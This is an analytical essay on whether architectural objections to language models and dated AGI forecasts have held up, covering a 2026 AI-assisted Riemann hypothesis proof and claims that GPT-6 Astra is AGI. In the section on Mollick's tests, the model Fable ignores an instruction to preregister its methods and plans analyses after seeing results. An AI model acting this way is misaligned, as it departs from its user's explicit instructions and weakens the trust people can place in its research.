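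The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted that failure. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he argued that the early programs worked because their problems had a few clear rules. He thought everyday life was different because people rely on a sense of what matters that they cannot write down. Armstrong and colleagues call his work very prescient, and they see this as a problem for anyone trying to identify good forecasters in advance. By all reasonable measures, the leading researchers who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name, should have been more reliable than Dreyfus. In *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong and colleagues class his methods as philosophical argument, non-expert judgement and comparisons to similar cases.

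Dreyfus is the best precedent for today's architectural arguments. He said that one kind of system could not supply something intelligence needs. He was right about that kind of system, and a better one took a long time to arrive. He was less accurate about the source of the missing ability, which he thought depended on having a body and human needs. In 1992 he extended this doubt to neural networks, which he expected to generalize in inhuman ways if they lacked a body and human needs. LLMs have since learned a good deal from text about what matters to people. Dreyfus also underrated chess programs, and he lost a game to one in 1967.

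In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent. He thought great chess drew on the same flexible perception as the rest of human thought. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Hofstadter had already conceded the point in 1996, after an earlier match between Deep Blue and Kasparov.

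In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense made of Winograd schemas, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Changing "big" to "small" changes what "it" refers to, so he reasoned that word statistics would not be enough to pass. Language models nevertheless scored about 90% in 2019. Two of Levesque's collaborators on the test, writing with Gary Marcus and others, later accepted that programs had defeated it but denied that those programs had common sense. Either the test did not require common sense or training on text can produce some, and in both cases Levesque's original reasoning fails.

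### Forecasts that came too early

Optimists have also said what AI would need, usually by implying that it needed little beyond what they already had.

| Forecast | Made | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing: a machine fools 30% of judges in a five-minute conversation | 1950 | 2000 | GPT-4.5 fooled 73% in a 2025 experiment |
| Simon and Newell: a computer is the world's best chess player | 1958 | 1968 | 1997 |
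| Simon and Newell: a computer finds and proves an important new theorem | 1958 | 1968 | 1996 at the earliest, with the Robbins problem |
| Simon: machines can do any work a person can do | 1965 | 1985 | Not yet |
| Geoffrey Hinton: AI does better than radiologists | 2016 | 2021 | Only on some narrow tasks by then |
| Elon Musk: a Tesla drives itself across the United States | 2016 | 2017 | Tesla missed the date |

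Simon and Newell were optimistic because a program they had written with a colleague had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on logic. They expected the same methods to keep working. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies that lead to such overconfidence. One is to treat each success on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to counting a monkey's climb up a tree as progress towards the moon.

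Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a related mistake when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He was thinking only of reading images, but radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the result. In 2025, American programmes offered a record number of radiology training places. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

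A long series of missed dates does not show that a technology is still far off. In 2021, Mitchell gave self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as examples of technologies that had proved much harder than people expected. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, while robots are still poor at housework. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) is extremely sceptical and lists failed promises about self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, but it also warns that showing a technology *won't* arrive is harder than it seems.

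### Marcus's wall

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (*Nautilus*, March 2022), Gary Marcus argued that larger networks had become better at predicting words without coming to understand them, that the trends behind scaling were not laws of nature and might stop, and that AI would need symbols as well as networks. ChatGPT came out that November and GPT-4 the following March.

The title of Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" suggests that deep learning would soon stop improving, which was wrong by a wide margin. Much of the essay supports a different claim, that pretraining on more text would never be enough to make networks reliable. That claim is much easier to defend, because the later gains owe a lot to reinforcement learning, chains of thought and tools, and models still invent facts.

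His predictions about GPT-4, published in December 2022 before its release, were easier to check. He correctly predicted that it would still make things up and reason unreliably, and that it would not be an AGI. His prediction that other programs would not be able to rely on its output was less accurate, since developers were soon building software around it.

Marcus has also offered bets. In May 2022, after Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, Marcus offered him $100,000 at even odds and named five things AI would not be able to do by then:

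- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus would have lost if AI managed three of the five tasks, but Musk never accepted the bet. AI now looks close to managing the last task, although "any proof" is a high standard, but it still looks far from working as a cook. In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI could do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Three of the ten are a Pulitzer-standard book, an Oscar-standard screenplay and a Nobel-standard discovery, so Brundage can win only if AI manages at least one of them. That bet has a year left.

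### Ruthenis's bear case

Thane Ruthenis argued in 2023 that LLMs cannot make new templates for thought. In March 2025, he turned his doubts into a detailed forecast. *A Bear Case* predicted that no known way of improving AI would lead to AGI.

| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Each new GPT, up to GPT-6, brings only small improvements | Wrong by GPT-6, though GPT-5 did disappoint many people |
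| AI probably beats FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2025 | Too optimistic: the best models solved about 40% of the main set |
| Much longer chains of thought do not lead to AI "solving" mathematics | Looks wrong, though major problems remain open |
| Reinforcement learning does not carry over to areas where answers are hard to check | Undecided, with some evidence on his side |
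| Models fail reliably outside the tasks they were trained for | Too strong, since models learned the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games |
| Agents break down once a program becomes complex | Wrong for much software work |
| Reports of AI making discoveries by itself turn out to be misleading | Wrong in mathematics, less clear elsewhere |
| LLMs are still only tools in the 2030s, and AGI needs a different approach | Not due yet |

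In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy was already describing agents that could work for an hour and coherently restructure an entire code base, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*.

Most of the failed predictions come from one idea about how LLMs work. Ruthenis thought LLMs could solve only problems whose solutions were in the training data, and problems very close to those. The proof of an open conjecture cannot be in the training data. To keep the idea, he would have to count as "close" even results that mathematicians had failed to find for decades, and the idea would then rule out very little.

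Ruthenis also took early failures as evidence of a permanent limit. AutoGPT, a 2023 program, let GPT-4 set its own sub-tasks and work through them, but it soon got stuck. He argued that if LLMs had even the beginnings of real autonomy, this crude setup would have revealed it. Agents built on later models can work for hours, so AutoGPT's failure was evidence about GPT-4 but very little about its successors.

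Ruthenis wrote beforehand that if mathematics was solved, he did not know how to estimate the consequences, and that it might invalidate his other predictions. AI companies have not solved all of mathematics, but they have come much closer than he expected.

### What surveys of researchers can add

A survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, had 475 respondents, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that doubts about LLMs were mainstream.

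The view of the 76% is harder to test, because the question had no date and "current approaches" could mean pretraining alone or could include the reasoning models that had appeared a few months earlier. Someone could also answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new idea to lead to AGI within five years.

A larger survey did ask for dates. Sarma and colleagues report that its median estimate for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted one year before. The estimate for full automation of all jobs moved from 2164 to 2116. The survey appeared in a journal in October 2025, but researchers answered it in 2023, so it doesn't show what experts think after the results of 2026. A 13-year shift in one year also suggests that the respondents had little basis for their estimates. Individual forecasters have continued to move toward earlier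 dates. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind recently raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

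Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis in terms of prime numbers. If each whole number x independently had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, we would expect about 37,607,950,000 primes below a trillion. The actual count is 37,607,912,018, so the estimate is off by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error for numbers up to n never grows much beyond √n, which is a million here.

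The proof consisted of 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof after four checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved that exact statement, and several proof checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages, accepted every step.

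Hardly anyone had expected this in 2026. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt denied that an AI proof was clearly on the horizon, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). He listed obstacles including long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data, though he allowed that some of them might soon be overcome. Litt had bet at even odds that nobody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and lost with about six weeks left. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had tried the problem and failed, although it made progress on a related one. Scientific American headlined an article on that attempt *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. A week before the proof, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected no proof until 2035, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

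Two mathematicians had given architectural reasons. Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) in July that AI could not yet create a delicate 150-page proof, because such a proof takes hundreds of steps and language models fill gaps with plausible nonsense. He was right about the weakness, but a remedy already existed in Lean, the proof checker he has spent years promoting. His argument applied only to a model working without a checker.

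Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist, said in October that the problem needed something beyond current AI and might remain unsolved until 2050. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that he expected a person and a machine to solve it together, using a new kind of AI and a new kind of mathematics. He was right about the partnership but wrong about the date by more than two decades and, unless Anthropic's internal model has a new design, wrong about the AI as well. It is still unclear whether the mathematics is new. Alpöge describes simple new ideas in the proof, while Tao said after it appeared that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from it.

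### Was it a warning sign?

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that this was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is too low an enrichment for a weapon but shows that the process works.

He had named the Riemann hypothesis himself in December 2024, when he told readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved it, because they would get that news eventually. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* adds an older example from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. Bostrom used the example to show how a harmless goal could lead to disaster, not to suggest that a proof would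 be a sign of danger.

Naming the problem in advance answers the objection that a company trying thousands of problems will announce the ones that happened to suit its model. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that AI systems had solved hundreds of open problems since September. Mowshowitz points out that this kind of selection is a much less plausible explanation for a problem people had singled out beforehand. A warning sign also needs a reason connecting it to the danger. Yudkowsky's reason was that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI.

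Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew an even larger conclusion from the proof. He said it showed that AI had passed the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field, and that what remained was knowledge and context specific to each, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. Wang was ranking tasks by how hard people find them, as Hofstadter did with chess. People find the Riemann hypothesis much harder than running a kitchen, but the order may be different for machines.

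Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but denied that AGI had arrived. He gave three main reasons:

1. Alpöge guided the work throughout, and an AGI would not have needed him.
2. The proof depended on Lean and on its library, mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over several years.
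3. A program can check a proof, while in fields such as medicine and business there is usually no such check.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because nobody had proved the hypothesis in 167 years, so a machine could need help with it and still be as generally capable as a person. Alpöge chose the direction by combining two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, but he says Claude then far outpaced him. Marcus also mentioned the proof's 250,000 pages and its inelegance. Alpöge has since said the page count was a joke, and others quickly cut the code from 17 million lines to 300,000 or fewer, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*.

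Marcus is right that medicine has nothing like mathlib. He also compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory, which used brute force in a special-purpose way and led to little else. But the comparison leaves out that engineers built Deep Blue for chess, whereas Claude is a general language model that also writes software and answers tax questions. Claude may not be equally good at all of these, which is why Marcus's third reason matters.

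### Answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answers, so Karpathy thinks the tasks AI can automate are those whose results people can verify, even if they could not have specified how to get them. In mid-2025 there were rumours that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" that would extend this training to every field. The Decoder found in April 2026 that nothing concrete had come of the rumours.

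In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their own evidence is the experiment in which reviewers rejected both research papers written by agents. Two papers are a small sample. The gap could also grow while AI improves steadily at open-ended tasks, if it improves faster at verifiable ones.

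The difference also appears within mathematics. Aaronson noted on the day of the announcement that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had needed retraction. Much of the reliability therefore came from the checker, even in the field where AI is strongest.

Marcus and Yudkowsky both think the methods behind the proof should work best where people can test the answer, but they disagree about how much that covers. The most important case is AI research, which looks testable because researchers can measure whether a new training method improves a model's score. In Epoch AI's experiment, which had such a score, the better of the two models still achieved only 15% of the human method's gain.

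One possible reason is the time each test takes. If checking a step of a proof takes a minute, a system can run about 60,000 checks in sequence in six weeks. If testing a training method takes a day, it can run 42. Drug trials are slower still, and a company may have to wait years to learn whether its strategy was sound. Verifiability is therefore a matter of degree, and a field can have clear right answers but provide too few of them to learn from. If this explanation is right, AI's abilities should spread first to fields where tests are quick or can be replaced by simulations. It doesn't establish that open-ended work requires a different kind of AI, since people learn to do such work even though they also get little feedback on it.

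### Which claims could have come out either way?

A claim that some task requires general intelligence fails as soon as a narrow system does the task, but it can't be confirmed until a general AI exists. So every claim of this kind that has been settled has turned out false, as Hofstadter's did, and this would be the case even if most such claims were true. The record is also skewed against the optimists, because until AGI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong, even if AGI is coming next year.

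Claims that general intelligence requires some property X are much harder to refute, because that would take a generally intelligent system without X. People do not agree that any such system exists, so neither Newell and Simon's hypothesis nor Dreyfus's view about bodies has clearly failed, but this is not evidence for either. History shows fairly clearly that people are bad at judging which tasks need general intelligence, but it shows much less about whether they can judge what general intelligence needs. There is an indirect reason to doubt that they can, because Hofstadter inferred what chess requires from how people play it, and many lists of AGI's requirements rest on the same kind of inference.

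Forecasts that AI will or won't do something by a fixed date are more informative, because they can prove right or wrong. Sceptics have been right in some cases, including Marcus's main predictions about GPT-4. More recently they have mostly been wrong, as Litt, Tao and Ruthenis were, and Cole Wyeth lost his bet on time horizons. Nearly all of their failed forecasts were about mathematics, software or puzzles, and none so far has been about the physical task of cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

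Even these examples are a selection, because people remember the striking hits and misses. In July 2026 a social media user called Myk wrote a story in which the Riemann hypothesis is proved on 21 November 2026. The Lean community did certify the proof that day, although the proof in Myk's story fits in a tweet. When thousands of people are guessing, somebody will get the day right. A fair count would start from a list of forecasts collected before the results came in, but Sarma and colleagues find that the field still has too few resolved forecasts to judge how reliable its forecasters are.

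## Has the first general AI already been built?

If AGI already exists, claims that a design like its own could never be enough are false. Two executives said in September 2026 that it does exist, referring to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He left users to decide whether Astra itself qualified and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

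Neither of them named a test for AGI. Huang had offered one in March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Roytburg points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) that Huang didn't mention this test in September. Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). This financial interest is a reason to give Huang's opinion little weight, but it isn't evidence that he is wrong.

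OpenAI's leaders didn't agree with one another either. About a week before the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, its head of research, said it had come 80% of the way, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, reaching AGI would have ended some of OpenAI's payments, but the two companies removed that condition in April 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, Brockman now calls AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", so his claim is very hard to check.

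### The academic case

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was here, and they gave clearer reasons. They pointed out that LLMs could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of ability. He considers the first LLMs general even though they were barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, because a system that masters it can take on an open-ended range of other tasks. People with brain damage can lose language and still play chess or do mathematics, but he thinks LLMs have no such division between language and reasoning.

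In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Their standard is enough breadth and depth of ability, and they note that nobody expects a person to be free of mistakes or expert in every subject. They also deny that general intelligence requires a body or learning the way humans do.

In a passage Briggs reproduces in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, the philosopher Edward Feser objected that their case amounts to the Turing test, which can't tell real intelligence from a clever simulation. That distinction may matter for philosophy of mind, but it matters little for AGI as most people in this dispute define it. A system that files correct tax returns has done an accountant's work even if its intelligence is only simulated.

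A better objection is that a good test result is weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person, as Chollet argued about chess. Marcus argues similarly in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that an AGI would do well on benchmarks, but doing well on them doesn't make a system an AGI. He thinks flexibility, generality and reliability are still missing.

### Comparing Astra with the tests people had proposed

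The AGI Society, which runs a long-standing research conference on general AI, responded to Brockman and Huang a week after the launch. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that there is no generally accepted test for AGI, and compares Astra with many of the tests that researchers have proposed. The evidence is uneven:

| Test | What the system must do | Evidence for GPT-6 Astra |
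|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Pass for a person in conversation | From earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace test | Create something its designers cannot explain from its design | From earlier GPT models only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games in few actions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Do at least eight of them | One or two, by Marcus's count |

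The AGI Society also lists older proposals that go well beyond conversation. In the coffee test, which it attributes to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. In the robot student test, a machine has to earn a university degree by taking the same classes as people. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, in which AI has to do the jobs people ordinarily do. Nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the abilities these proposals cover, and a model without a robot body cannot pass the coffee test.

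Marcus gave his count in a reply to Huang, which Business Today reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. But he and Brundage proposed their test as a sufficient condition, with success on eight tasks as strong evidence of generality. Failing the test is much weaker evidence that a system lacks generality, since hardly any adult could write the Oscar-standard screenplay on the list.

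Astra can also get credit for work done by other models. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. As the AGI Society points out, abilities spread across several systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them. This matters more for whether Astra itself is an AGI than for whether AGI has arrived, because a company could connect the models and offer them as one system.

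### A score out of 100

The most detailed attempt to measure how close AI is to AGI is the 100-point scale in *A Definition of AGI*, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025. The scale covers ten abilities drawn from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Fortune (2026) calls the most empirically validated model of human cognition.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
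| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points in 29 months. At that rate it would reach 100 in early 2029, but that projection is unreliable because three of the ten scores did not change. GPT-5 stored no more than GPT-4 did, and it still lost points on retrieval for inventing facts. Newer models would presumably reason better, since Astra can work out unfamiliar games, but better reasoning can't make up for a score of zero on another ability.

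Requiring a score of 100 is also too strict. A deaf adult would lose most of the ten points for hearing without being any less generally intelligent. Which points are missing matters, because being unable to store anything new affects far more kinds of work than being unable to hear.

### Mollick's tests of Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, used a looser standard when he tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he counts an AI as AGI if it matches most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He admits that this definition leaves out most jobs, because they also involve other people and the physical world.

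He asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console, for which he could find no public instructions. Fable read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six games that worked first time. He also asked it to launch a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and take at most 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 governments to produce the first issues.

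Mollick says the business plan would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had produced it at the end of a semester. But he stopped the experiment before Fable could run the business, partly because he worried it would take customers' money and give them a poor product or service. The test is therefore good evidence that Fable can plan a business, but almost no evidence that it can run one.

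Fable's work on a research task had clearer weaknesses. It found that new company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. Fable chose the question, found the data and wrote the paper, and Mollick spent less than an hour on the project. But he had told it to register its methods publicly in advance, and it never did. It also made some of its plans after it had earlier results. The paper grew to 182 pages because Fable responded to every criticism by adding a new analysis and cut nothing.

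Fable had similar trouble when Mollick asked for an enjoyable website based on a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick's complaint, but it hadn't detected any of them itself.

Mollick concludes that Fable is "almost" AGI. He chose the tasks and judged most of the results himself, so this is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. He found that Fable could usually do a better version of the work but couldn't tell that its first version wasn't good enough. Most lists of what AGI requires omit this weakness, so his opinion is still useful.

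### What other critics find missing

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched *all* human cognitive abilities (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). He was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but most definitions of general AI don't require a system to match every human ability. A system can fail at a few trivial tasks and still do roughly the full range of cognitive work, provided those failures don't repeatedly disrupt that work.

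Walsh also argues that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of general intelligence, and that the word "general" probably means no single test will ever be enough. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney goes further and says nobody can conclude that Astra is AGI without a stable definition. If she is right, the lack of a stable definition also prevents anyone from ruling out that Astra is AGI.

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that Astra saves him time but lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself. He may be right about creativity. But an AI that could do everything Goertzel can do, only faster, would be an AGI by almost any definition, so he presumably means that Astra matches him only on the tasks he gives it.

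### Three kinds of definition, three verdicts

| Standard | Do the systems of late 2026 meet it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic: better than people at most valuable work | Probably not | Reliable work without supervision, and physical work if it counts |
| Breadth: the range of a well-educated adult | No | Lasting memory, and probably some social and perceptual abilities |
| Learning: picking up new skills from little experience | Undecided | Evidence from outside small, rule-bound worlds |

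OpenAI's economic definition requires a system to be "highly autonomous" and to outperform people. OpenAI's own figures put Astra at 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with several steps, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Without human scores on the same tasks, these figures can't show whether Astra outperforms people. OpenAI's GDPval test, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, is closer to the definition, but Tech Trenches found no GDPval result in the launch materials. Even GDPval consists of one-off tasks, while most jobs last for months.

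Reliability is a better reason to say no. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. If Astra were equally likely to fail at every point in a task, the 80% figure would be nearly four hours. So Astra fails on short tasks more often than its 12-hour figure suggests, and an employer would still need somebody to check its work.

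Investors don't seem to expect an economic transformation soon. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. They have risen by three to four points since 2021, but he attributes part of the rise to spending on data centres. He also cites a finding by two MIT economists that long-term US government bond yields fell on average around major model releases. This evidence concerns the economic effects investors expect from AI, which depend on how fast companies adopt it as well as on its abilities.

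No existing model is a general AI under the breadth definitions. A model's score of zero for memory storage could rise considerably if its saved notes counted as memory, but leading models still have gaps under Google DeepMind's framework, which would allow such notes. According to Huxiu's summary, DeepMind's view in March was that leading models beat most people at mathematics and factual recall but fall behind them in learning from new experience, following long conversations and reading social situations.

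Chollet's definition is the one Astra comes closest to meeting, because it cleared most ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer actions than the typical person. But those games are small closed worlds, and Astra discarded the notation it had invented for them, as Huxiu notes, so it didn't build on what it had learned from one task to the next.

Huxiu takes the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived as a sign that it hasn't, since its arrival should end the argument. That doesn't follow, because people disagree partly about what counts as AGI, and Agüera y Arcas would have said years ago that it had arrived.

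### What each answer would mean for the dispute

Suppose GPT-6 Astra is the first general AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, methods that sceptics said would not be enough. Brockman had already said in April that text models were "going to go to AGI", according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. If he was right, general AI doesn't require a body, or weights that keep changing while people use the model.

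Explicit symbols and world models might still be requirements, but Astra would have met them through training. In the ARC games it wrote down symbolic models of how each game worked. Marcus, who has called for such models for nearly a decade, found this "extraordinarily vindicating" in a comment that gleem reproduced in *On Progress Toward AGI*. He can fairly say that he was right about what AI needed. The architectural argument would then have failed at its second premise, because a present system turned out to be able to meet the requirements.

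OpenAI hasn't said how Astra works. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to describe its architecture. He called it a detail whether a model is a transformer or keeps its memory in its weights, and said that having models write notes to themselves had gone "unreasonably far". If Astra does contain an important new design, sceptics could say they were right that an idea was missing, though they would still have been wrong about how long general AI would take.

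A yes answer is also evidence against only those people who used the same definition of general AI. LLMs were general in Agüera y Arcas's sense before Patel wrote that AI needed continual learning, but Patel was asking when AI could replace most office workers, and calling Astra AGI doesn't show that it can. LeCun speaks of human-like intelligence, so he could call Astra AGI without changing his argument.

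If the first general AI has not yet been built, the sceptics are right about today's systems, but their explanation may still be wrong. Unreliable work, a lack of lasting memory and poor judgement of one's own output could each have more than one cause. Fable's failure to notice that a website was dull, for example, might come from its architecture, or from training that mostly rewards answers a program can check. If training is the cause, the same kind of network should improve once developers find a good way to reward taste and restraint, but if the architecture is the cause, it should keep missing such problems however they train it.
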